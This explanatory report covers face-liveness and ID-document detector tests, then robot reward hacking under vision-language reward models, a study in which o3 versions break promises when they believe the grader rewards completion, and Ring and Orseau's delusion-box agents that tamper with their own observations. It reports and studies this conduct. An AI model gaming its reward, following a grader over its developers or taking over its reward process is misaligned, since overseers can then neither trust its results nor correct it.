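*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports tests of 82 passive face detectors from 45 developers. The developers submitted software in early 2023, and NIST ran it on its own computers with about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 bona fide ones. All 82 detectors could check for impostors, and 27 could also check for concealers.

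NIST named an attack type only if several developers detected it well. It identified the rest by number, partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to particular attacks. The table gives the share of impostor attacks that detectors missed with thresholds set to reject 1% of honest images.

| Attack type | Images | Best detector | Median detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints and screen replays | 1,417 | 0% | 40% |
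| Prints and screen replays, cropped | 1,417 | 0.5% | 41% |
| Flexible silicone masks | 207 | 0% | 82% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 89% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | 90% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | 92% |

Four detectors caught every ordinary print and replay, but the typical detector missed 40% of them, even though developers have studied these attacks longest. The "best" column combines results from different products, since no single detector came first on every type of attack. The silicone mask result is less certain than the print result because it comes from only 207 images, and a detector with a true miss rate of 1% would have a fair chance of catching them all.

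The medians make the detectors look somewhat worse than they are, because some detectors could not operate at exactly 1% BPCER. For example, one of iProov's two detectors failed to process 1.6% of the honest images. NIST counted each failure as an alarm, so no useful threshold could bring the detector's BPCER down to 1%, and NIST listed its miss rate as 100% for every attack type. But when NIST fixed the miss rate at 1%, the same detector had the best result on type 1, rejecting 6.9% of honest images. By this measure, the median detector rejected 14% of honest images to catch 99% of prints and replays.

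Results also depended on what a detector was checking for. One of CyberLink's detectors missed 1% of silicone masks when checking for impostors but 60% of the same masks when checking for concealers. On type 7 the two figures were 1.2% and 52%. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers aimed the two functions at different attacks. A product's score against impostors could therefore badly mislead a buyer who wanted to catch people hiding from a watch list.

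### Cropping out the frame and the hands

Most of NIST's print and replay images showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. NIST also ran the detectors on versions zoomed in far enough to remove both. The table shows how six detectors' miss rates changed, again with 1% of genuine images rejected.

| Detector | Full image | Cropped image |
|---|---|---|
| ID R&D (001) | 0% | 0.5% |
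| Alice Biometrics (001) | 0% | 22% |
| Innovatrics (001) | 1% | 35% |
| CyberLink (002) | 1.6% | 60% |
| PXL Vision (001) | 37% | 19% |
| YooniK (002) | 60% | 37% |

The first two detectors had identical scores on the full images, so a test with only those images would not have revealed the difference between them. The most natural explanation is that the Alice Biometrics detector relied partly on the frame and the hands, while the ID R&D detector needed only the face and its surface. CyberLink's detector seems to have relied on the surroundings even more.

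A detector can reasonably use the surroundings, since a hand holding the edge of a tablet is excellent evidence of a replay. But a picture of a face can also be shown with its edges out of view, so a detector that depends on seeing them will keep its score only while attacks include a visible frame.

Ngan and colleagues' summary describes errors as rising across all algorithms, but their own table contradicts this. Several weak detectors improved, including the last two listed, and the median hardly moved. Zooming in may have helped by giving detectors a closer view of the printed or displayed surface. However, NIST lists only one set of still images of honest users, and if it did not crop those too, a detector could have improved simply by treating tightly framed faces as suspicious. That gain would disappear for honest users who hold the phone close.

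### Adding up the scores of four detectors

NIST also combined detectors by simply adding their scores for each image. For impostor attacks, it used one detector each from CyberLink, ID R&D, Kakao Brain and STCON.

| Attack type | CyberLink | ID R&D | Kakao Brain | STCON | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 18% | 10% | 7% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Type 4 | 13% | 42% | 66% | 19% | 10% |
| Type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 6% | 72% | 0.6% |
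| Prints and replays, cropped | 60% | 0.5% | 3.1% | 6% | 0% |

The combined detectors beat the best single detector in every row, even where two or three of them were poor. Adding scores keeps each detector's confidence, which a vote would discard, so one confident detector can outweigh several that lean slightly the other way.

The gain varied a lot. On type 1, the miss rate fell from 7% to 0.4%, which implies that the four detectors had mostly failed on different images. On type 4, it fell only from 13% to 10%. Two of the four were weak on type 4, and the detectors may also have failed on many of the same images.

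These figures are probably a little optimistic, because NIST tested the combination on the same images it had used to pick the four detectors, each of which had done well on at least one attack type. A combination can also do worse than some of its members. To check for concealers, NIST summed the outputs of a different set of four detectors. That combination missed 15% of cropped prints and replays, although two of its members missed only 7% and 12% on their own.

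(Video helped some detectors too, but NIST had only 79 videos of impostor attacks, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.)

### The Homeland Security rally

The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial systems at the Maryland Test Facility in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. It published the liveness results in 2026, with codes in place of company names. According to Paravision (2026), one of the companies involved, the test used 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack. Class A consisted of cheap attacks such as printouts and screen replays, class B of moderate ones such as masks and cutout photos, and class C of attacks that required special hardware or more money.

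The test covered 12 passive and six active systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met the department's limit for BPCER, but only one met the limit for APCER. Two of the 18 systems, one passive and one active, met every minimum requirement. The table shows those two and a third system that let no attack through.

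| System | Kind | Attacks accepted | Real users rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | about 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% | 18 seconds |

Incode, another participant, says the published APCER is the figure for a system's worst attack subtype, not an average. The rally therefore followed ISO/IEC's worst-case approach. Paravision says the next-best passive system had an APCER of nearly 14%, eight times Paravision's own. That system, Incode's, may have stopped most other kinds of attack completely.

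Identy.io's perfect security score came with a 6% rejection rate for honest users on iPhones. At that rate, the system would turn away about 6,000 of 100,000 honest applicants on their first try, compared with about 500 for Paravision's system. On Android phones it rejected 3.4%, according to the company's release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). It would have met the department's 5% limit if the company had entered it only on Android.

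The speeds in the table are not comparable. Paravision's 2.3 seconds is the time its software took to process an already captured image, while the times for active systems cover the whole transaction with a live person. Paravision's advertised claim that its system is about ten times faster than the best active one compares these two different measurements.

The word "active" is also misleading. Identy.io says its detector is entirely passive, requiring no action from the user. It counted as active because the company's software controlled the capture, whereas the systems in the passive group received existing images. So the rally did not test whether challenges such as head turns improve detection. If anything, it compared software that controls the camera with software that does not, and that comparison is weak because the companies differed in many other ways.

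### Comparison with the department's earlier test

A predecessor, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, tested six active and 15 passive systems in 2024. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that the active systems rejected 3.5% to 58.6% of real users, so none met the DHS benchmark of under 3%. Nine of the passive systems met it. Two active and two passive systems caught every attack.

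The rally results are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the department relaxed its limit on rejected users from 3% to 5%, and the systems and attacks may have differed. These changes could explain why active systems seem to have become easier to use and passive ones less secure. Idemia's rally entry, with error rates of 4.8% and 3.3%, would have missed both earlier benchmarks.

Idemia's results also show that a perfect score on one test may not predict the result of the next. Its system caught every attack in the 2024 demonstration, but its rally entry let through 3.3% of the worst kind of attack. The company may have changed its product or its threshold, and the attacks may have been harder to detect.

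In the earlier test, active systems made errors particularly often with older people. The error rate was 9% for users aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. A company that tested its product mainly on young staff would have considerably underestimated its BPCER.

Companies' announcements are more favorable than the full results. The department withheld the companies' names, so a company that did badly could stay silent. Early on, only Paravision, Idemia and Identy.io, the three companies in the table, had revealed which rally entries were theirs.

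### Expensive attacks are not always harder to detect

A detector that catches an expensive mask will not necessarily catch a cheap printout. In the 2024 demonstration, fewer systems met the benchmark as attacks became more sophisticated, but this pattern did not hold for every system. The median system missed 2% of printouts and screens, while one missed 88%.

Aware entered both an active and a passive system in the rally. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the active system blocked every attack in classes A and B, and that the passive one blocked every attack in class C. The passive system still exceeded the APCER limit, so it must have failed on at least one attack in class A or B. The active system met the limit on rejected users and did well on speed and satisfaction. Idemia's was the only active system to meet every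 requirement, so Aware's must also have exceeded the APCER limit, and its failures must have been in class C.

The classes describe the attacker's effort, but how hard an attack is to detect depends on which flaws the detector has learned to recognise. A costly mask may have an obvious seam or an unnatural texture that a good print lacks. A security certificate that covers only "high-level" attacks is therefore weak evidence about low-level ones, and a buyer needs results for each.

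Certificates from commercial laboratories can also be more favourable than the department's tests. Identy.io had earlier scored 0% on both APCER and BPCER at iBeta, a private laboratory, in tests using attacks that the company considers equivalent to classes A and B. Its APCER result held up in the rally, but its BPCER rose to 6% on iPhones. Incode's rally entry missed the APCER limit, but a few months later the company scored 0% on both measures in iBeta's hardest test. Incode attributes the improvement to further work on its models, but the two tests used different attacks, so the scores alone don't show whether the detector was better or the test was easier.

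### Poor light and no assistant

NIST's images show cooperative people, roughly centred and with neutral expressions. Someone opening a bank account at home may be in a dark room with nobody to help. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how such conditions affect honest users.

The researchers photographed 634 paid volunteers in September 2024 with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. In two of the three set-ups, a staff member guided the volunteer and checked the picture, once in office light (600 to 650 lux) and once in near-darkness (0 to 20 lux). In the third, volunteers followed on-screen instructions, and an app took the picture automatically at the office light level. The researchers then ran nine commercial passive detectors on the images. Each vendor had set its detector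 to reject about 1% of real users.

| Set-up | Detectors rejecting under 3% on every phone | Average share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff | 7 of 9 | 4% |
| Automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 8% |
| Low light, with staff | 1 of 9 | 14% |

Rejection rates varied widely around the averages. One detector rejected nobody in office light on any phone, but in low light it rejected 66% of people on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. Another rejected up to 44% in office light, although its vendor's target was 1%.

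To estimate the effect on a typical system, Howard and colleagues fitted a model in which p is the chance that a real user is rejected:

log[p / (1 − p)] = −4.27 + effect of the set-up

The effect on the log-odds of rejection is 0 for office light, 0.70 for automatic capture and 1.40 for low light. An effect of 1.40 multiplies the odds by e^1.40, or about four. The typical rejection rate therefore rises from 1.4% in office light to 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The model also allows for differences between vendors and between phones. The phone mattered almost as much as the vendor, but this is based on only three phones, a tiny sample of those in use.

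The automatic capture set-up removed the assistant, but its light was also warmer in colour and came more from the front, so the result cannot be attributed to the assistant's absence alone. The low-light condition was severe, and many people would presumably turn on a lamp. Even so, a company that tests only in a well-lit booth is likely to underestimate how many customers it will turn away.

Howard and colleagues measured only how often the detectors rejected real users, so their results do not show how many attacks the detectors would have missed in the dark. But they point out that these rejections can indirectly weaken security. Almost everyone who uses such a system is honest, so the operator will mostly hear complaints from rejected customers and may loosen the threshold to reduce them. The looser threshold then lets more attacks through in good light as well.

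Fingerprint systems may have similar trouble as they move from glass readers to phone cameras. A finger pressed on glass lies flat at a known distance, but a photographed finger can be at any angle, under uneven light and with faint ridges. An attacker can also show the camera a picture of a finger on a screen, and a detector tested on artificial fingers pressed against glass may not have been tested on such pictures.

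### Identity documents

Liveness is only one step in most remote identity checks. The applicant also photographs an identity document, and software checks that the document is genuine and that its portrait matches the selfie. The rally tested these steps separately. For matching, 10 of 16 systems met the department's minimum requirements, compared with two of 18 for liveness. Only one of seven document systems met all the minimum requirements, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

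These results fit the Ningbo error and suggest that developers have become much better at comparing two pictures than at telling whether a picture shows what it appears to show. The tasks had different requirements, so the results don't rank their difficulty exactly.

The document test used more than 2,000 documents from 24 US states, according to Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026). The fakes came from a government forensic laboratory. Microblink, which sells document checks, had the best overall result. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Microblink's system accepted 0.88% of fake documents and rejected 3.15% of genuine ones. Incode's system rejected fewer genuine documents (0.6%) but accepted more fakes (13.79%).

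If 1,000 of 100,000 submitted documents were fake, Microblink's system would, at these rates, accept about nine fakes and reject about 3,100 genuine documents, while Incode's would accept about 138 and reject about 600. An operator with plenty of staff to review rejections would prefer Microblink's. Incode advertises its result as the "lowest document fraud rate", but the figure is the rate at which its system rejected genuine documents. The system accepted fakes at a rate above the department's limit, as did four others.

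One anonymous system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fakes. Fakes were therefore more than three times as likely as genuine documents to be accepted. If the system received equal numbers of each, more than three-quarters of the documents it accepted would be fake.

Honest applicants have to pass every step, so errors in the separate steps also add up for them. If three independent steps each pass 95% of real users, only 0.95³, or about 86%, get through. For 90% to get through, each step has to pass about 96.5% on average. In the 2024 demonstration, the department evaluated more than 3,000 combinations of systems. Only 5% of them correctly verified at least 90% of legitimate users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

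## When a robot is trained on what a camera shows

In 2017, OpenAI's grasping robot learned to appear to grasp an object by blocking the camera's view of it with its manipulator. Unlike the attackers in the government tests, who were trying to fool a detector, nobody was trying to fool the people who evaluated the robot.

OpenAI's training method repeated three steps. First, a person watched two short clips of the robot and picked the one that looked closer to the goal. Second, a reward model, a program that scores behaviour, learned to predict these choices. Third, the robot practised, and a training algorithm adjusted its control program to raise the reward model's scores. People judged very little of this practice. When OpenAI used the same method to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, about 900 choices, made in less than an hour, guided some 70 hours of practice. A mistake in judging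 a few clips could therefore affect many movements that nobody watched.

This could happen without the robot intending it. The robot began by acting at random, and some of its movements presumably put the manipulator in front of the object. If those movements scored well, the algorithm made them more likely. The algorithm had no information about whether the manipulator was holding anything. OpenAI added thick white lines as visual cues for judging depth, which dealt with one illusion, but the training would still have strengthened any other illusion that the evaluators approved of.

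### Perceived and true success

A vision-language model can score every attempt, so many researchers would like it to replace the human evaluators. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's control program, or policy, on such a model's verdicts alone in a simulated nut assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The vision-language model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked the part up, and the robot learned to elicit these false verdicts.

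Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the problem by automatically rewriting the model's instructions until its verdicts fitted a few recorded demonstrations. They scored each version of the instructions as

score = TNR + 0.01 × TPR

where TNR is the share of incomplete attempts that the model correctly rejected and TPR is the share of completed ones that it correctly accepted. The small weight on TPR reflects how harmful false positives are in training. But it also means that instructions which make the model reject everything score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovered once it reached such instructions, so they ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result.

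*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared perceived and true success on a larger scale. Robots learned 40 tasks, such as opening drawers and picking up cans, starting from random movements and rewarded only by a model's estimate of their progress. With the paper's own reward model, also called SOLE-R1, they succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with seven using GPT-5 and five using Gemini. Most of the specialised reward models tested, including Robometer and RoboReward, led to almost no success outside a few tasks in one simulator.

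In the failures with GPT-5 and Gemini, perceived success was often high while true success was near zero, which researchers call reward hacking. In the failures with SOLE-R1, both were usually low. Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 recorded attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
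| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Missed a brief event, such as a first contact | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not determine an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The general-purpose models sometimes interpreted a blocked view as lifting, or a gripper near an object as a grasp. OpenAI's human evaluators made much the same mistakes in 2017. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the newest models, and Schroeder and colleagues were comparing them with their own system, so the size of the gap may not last. But reward hacking rose substantially when they trained SOLE-R1 without realistic failed attempts, which suggests a cause that has little to do with a model's general ability. Training mostly on successes does little to teach a model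 to distinguish a gripper near a handle from a gripper pulling it, much as ordinary training does little to teach an image classifier to distinguish cats from pictures of cats.

When SOLE-R1's cautious estimates stayed low and flat, the robot got no credit for useful partial steps and often failed to learn.

### A closed drawer that scored five out of five

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model rated the robot's progress from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared its ratings with human-checked ones. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, did best, with an average error of 0.67 points. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google built for robotics, came 11th with 0.91.

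They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using rewards from a person or from one of these two models. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini made some very simple errors. In one video the gripper collapsed beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In another the robot opened the drawer, and the model gave it 2. When Lee and colleagues asked for a description of the first video, the model wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and that the arm dragged the box back. They suggest that it filled in a typical story from partial evidence.

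They conclude that a reward model's accuracy on stored videos is a good guide to how well it will train a robot. In simulation, the correlation between the two was 0.83. That seems right as a general tendency, and the real-robot results agree. But average accuracy can hide one kind of error, and training can make that error more frequent even while the robot gets better at its task.

### The wrong drawer

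In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a case of this with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimetres further. The researchers took these outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers. The reward model, Robometer, never received that record. It received eight camera frames and the instruction, and returned a probability of success.

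Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the percentage-point change in these rates over 512 test attempts for each trained policy.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, following its developers' own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
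| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last row shows that learning the task does not inevitably cause the wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues eventually ran eight training runs with Robometer and eight with the true outcome, and a gap as large as the one they found would arise by chance about once in 5,000 such experiments. RoboReward 8B had ranked first of 22 models for accuracy, but it amplified the wrong-drawer failures about as much as Robometer did.

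A developer who watched only the success rate would have been pleased. Robometer also passed the usual accuracy check, with an AUROC of 0.850 for separating successes from failures. But its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common each is:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

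Of the initial policy's 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, so λ is 72/424, or 0.17. In the other 352 the robot mostly achieved little, and Robometer separated them from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The sum is

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

This is the same weakness as in ISO/IEC's hypothetical System 1, which caught nine types of attack but missed every attack of the tenth type. Reporting the worst kind of failure separately, as ISO/IEC recommends for spoof detectors, would have revealed the problem.

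Luo and colleagues traced the error to how Robometer used the instruction. They rescored stored attempts, changing only the instruction. With "pick up the cup", every score fell to almost zero. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. The score depended on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named.

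The opposite fault is a score that changes when the meaning of the instruction does not. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave models the same robot videos with reworded instructions. When the rewording turned an action into a goal or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated 61% of the videos as a failure under one wording and a success under another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 16% and RoboReward 8B for 11%. RoboReward's consistency is less reassuring because Jeung and colleagues built their test from RoboReward's own benchmark. A reward model can also score consistently because it gives the words little weight. Luo and colleagues found that RoboReward 8B, like Robometer, still preferred the middle drawer when the instruction named the top one.

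### Wrong objects and pictures

The upper drawer was real and the robot opened it, so this was not a depiction in the sense of a photograph or a screen. The frames also contained the evidence needed, unlike the signal from a perfect picture. They showed which drawer had moved, and a better reward model could have used that.

Training has the same effect in both cases, though, because the algorithm receives only the score. If opening the upper drawer earns nearly the same score as opening the middle one, training favours both. It would also favour putting a hand in front of an object if that earned the same score as a grasp. The effect depends on how the score compares with those of the robot's other attempts, as a short calculation shows.

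### Why training multiplies what scores well

Let p0(x) be the share of attempts that end in outcome x before training, and let r(x) be the score that the reward model gives to that outcome. Training looks for new shares p(x) that raise the average score. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original policy, so the quantity to maximise is

sum of p(x) r(x) − β × sum of p(x) log[p(x) / p0(x)]

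The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far p has moved from p0. The constant β sets the size of the penalty, so a small β means strong training. The shares must add up to 1, which brings in a constant μ, a Lagrange multiplier. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(x) is zero:

r(x) − β log[p(x) / p0(x)] − β − μ = 0

Since β and μ are the same for every outcome, log[p(x) / p0(x)] equals r(x)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the best new shares:

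p*(x) ∝ p0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Training thus multiplies each outcome's share by exp(r/β) and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. The formula has no term for whether the outcome is what the developer wanted.

Suppose a policy much like the one in the drawer task has 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer failures and 69% other failures. These outcomes score 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2 respectively (invented figures), and β is 0.5.

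| Outcome | Share before | Multiplied by | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | e^1.6 ≈ 4.95 | 0.842 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | e^1.5 ≈ 4.48 | 0.627 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 | 1.029 | 41% |

Success doubles and wrong-drawer failures nearly double, even though the reward model correctly ranks success above them. Other failures become less common. When training is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its score is above the average for all attempts, which here is 0.38. On the real initial policy, Robometer's mean score was 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 overall.

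Stronger training makes small differences between the top scores decisive. The next table uses the same starting shares and varies only β and the score for the wrong drawer. Each cell gives the share of successes, then the share of wrong-drawer failures.

| β | Wrong drawer scores 0.75 | Wrong drawer scores 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34%, 25% | 32%, 29% |
| 0.1 | 66%, 33% | 42%, 57% |
| 0.02 | 94%, 6% | 9%, 91% |

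In the right-hand column, success more than doubles before it collapses. If a developer stopped at β = 0.1, the policy would succeed far more often than it did at the start, but it would open the wrong drawer in most attempts.

Luo and colleagues observed such a collapse in a restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the robot's movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. Across 26 such restricted settings, the formula's predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes.

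The formula is only approximate when training can alter the whole policy. It gives increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, based on the initial policy's 512 attempts and the rise in Robometer's score. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

One reason for the discrepancy is that the formula can only reweight what the robot already does. An outcome with a share of zero stays at zero, whereas real training also produces new behaviour. But a very rare outcome can become common. If one attempt in 1,000 produces an illusion that scores 1.0, the rest score 0.3 and β is 0.1, the illusion's share rises from 0.1% to 52%. This may be roughly how a few accidental movements in front of a camera became a robot's habit.

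### Predictions made before training

An explanation that fits existing results is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Luo and colleagues therefore moved to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack took the place of a correct one. In this task, the relevant comparison for a wrong stack's score was the score of a correct stack, not the average over all attempts.

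When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions, whichever cube the robot had used. The researchers predicted that training with this decoy would increase wrong stacks if the decoy was in the second position, but not if the target was. They also predicted no increase when the target was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the target better, so its scores favoured the target's position overall.

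| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the second position | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in the second position | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Near-red or blue decoy in the second position | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the last two arrangements the robot's success rate rose to 88% and 84%, so the same reward model that failed in one arrangement worked well after the two cubes had swapped places. A developer who tested only the second arrangement would have missed the problem in the first.

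This gives developers a check to run before training. They let the initial policy make some attempts, label the outcomes, score the attempts with the reward model, and compare the scores of wrong-object failures with those of the attempts they could replace. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for this, while one training run used 5,040. The check was right in all nine studies where they applied it, and in seven they had made the prediction in advance. It requires that someone has thought of the failure and that the initial policy produces it at least occasionally, so it would miss an illusion that first appears halfway through training.

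### Putting the other objects back

Wrong-drawer attempts get their score by moving an object that the instruction does not name, so Luo and colleagues corrected for that movement. After each simulated attempt, they copied the simulation's state, put every unnamed object back where it had started, and rendered the camera frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames, in which the upper drawer never moved. The mean score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes hardly changed.

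Training on these re-rendered frames raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the true outcome. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

Two further experiments tested whether the reset was responsible. When the researchers rendered the frames again without moving anything back, the wrong-object failures returned. They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. Successes then fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer that far.

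Finally, the researchers ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka Research 3 robot arm with a matching cabinet. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and the true outcome has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly certain but its size is not. The policies trained on re-rendered frames ran after the others, which slightly weakens the comparison with them.

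The repair works only where a developer can reset the scene, which in practice means a simulator. It also would not have stopped OpenAI's robot from faking a grasp, because the robot's own manipulator created the misleading view and the method leaves the robot where it ended up. All of this evidence comes from two tasks, and none of the experiments placed a photograph or a screen in the scene.

### Models that learn to side with their grader

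None of these robots needed to represent the reward model to exploit it. A language model might represent its grader, since it can learn from its training text that graders exist and what they tend to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking only to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that repeats actions that earned reward, without any concept of reward, does not meet this definition.

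Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the beliefs of two copies of a model by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task by any means. The documents never described how AI models behave, so neither copy could simply imitate behaviour it had read about in them.

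The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader believed to reward completion | Promise broken, grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

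The late version followed the grader far more closely, even though in both conditions it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. It broke the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. Its honesty in that condition may therefore depend on what it expects a grader to reward.

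In 14 other coding tests, the researchers used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to follow the grader rose on average over the training run, though the amount varied by test. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preference between them changed much less, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply more responsive to the documents in general. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one authority, and on short coding tasks it identified that authority every time.

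Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen its tendency to follow the grader's preference. Switching that preference shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by 33 percentage points on average, and that of a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests by 86 points. These models lacked the safety training that a released product would have, so the results don't show how often products behave this way. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training reliably removes the tendency, because it has nothing to penalise when a reward-seeking model correctly predicts the grader's preference.

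The difference matters when a developer improves a reward sensor. A robot that has only learned to block one camera will keep blocking it after the developer adds a second, and its scores will fall until further training changes its behaviour. A reward-seeking model could change its behaviour as soon as it learned about the second camera. Højmark and colleagues warn that, in the extreme, such a model might try to take over the reward process, for instance by altering several measurements at once.

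## When an agent can alter the measurements

The worry that an agent might take over its own reward process is older than language models. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an ideally rational agent would do if it could control its own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world that could turn any observation into any other.

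### The delusion box

At each step t the world produces an observation e(t), and the agent receives

o(t) = d(e(t))

where d is a program that the agent itself writes. At first d changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite it at any step. It therefore chooses both how to act on the world and what it will observe. Ring and Orseau compared four agents with unlimited computing power that differ mainly in what they try to maximise.

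| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal it receives | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal | Supplies those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its inputs | Replaces the world with something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids regular use |

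The first agent's choice comes down to a short calculation. Let P be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and let r be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P, since it brings a reward of 1 whenever the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

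P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is 67% sure there is one. If honest work brings 0.9, the figure is 91%.

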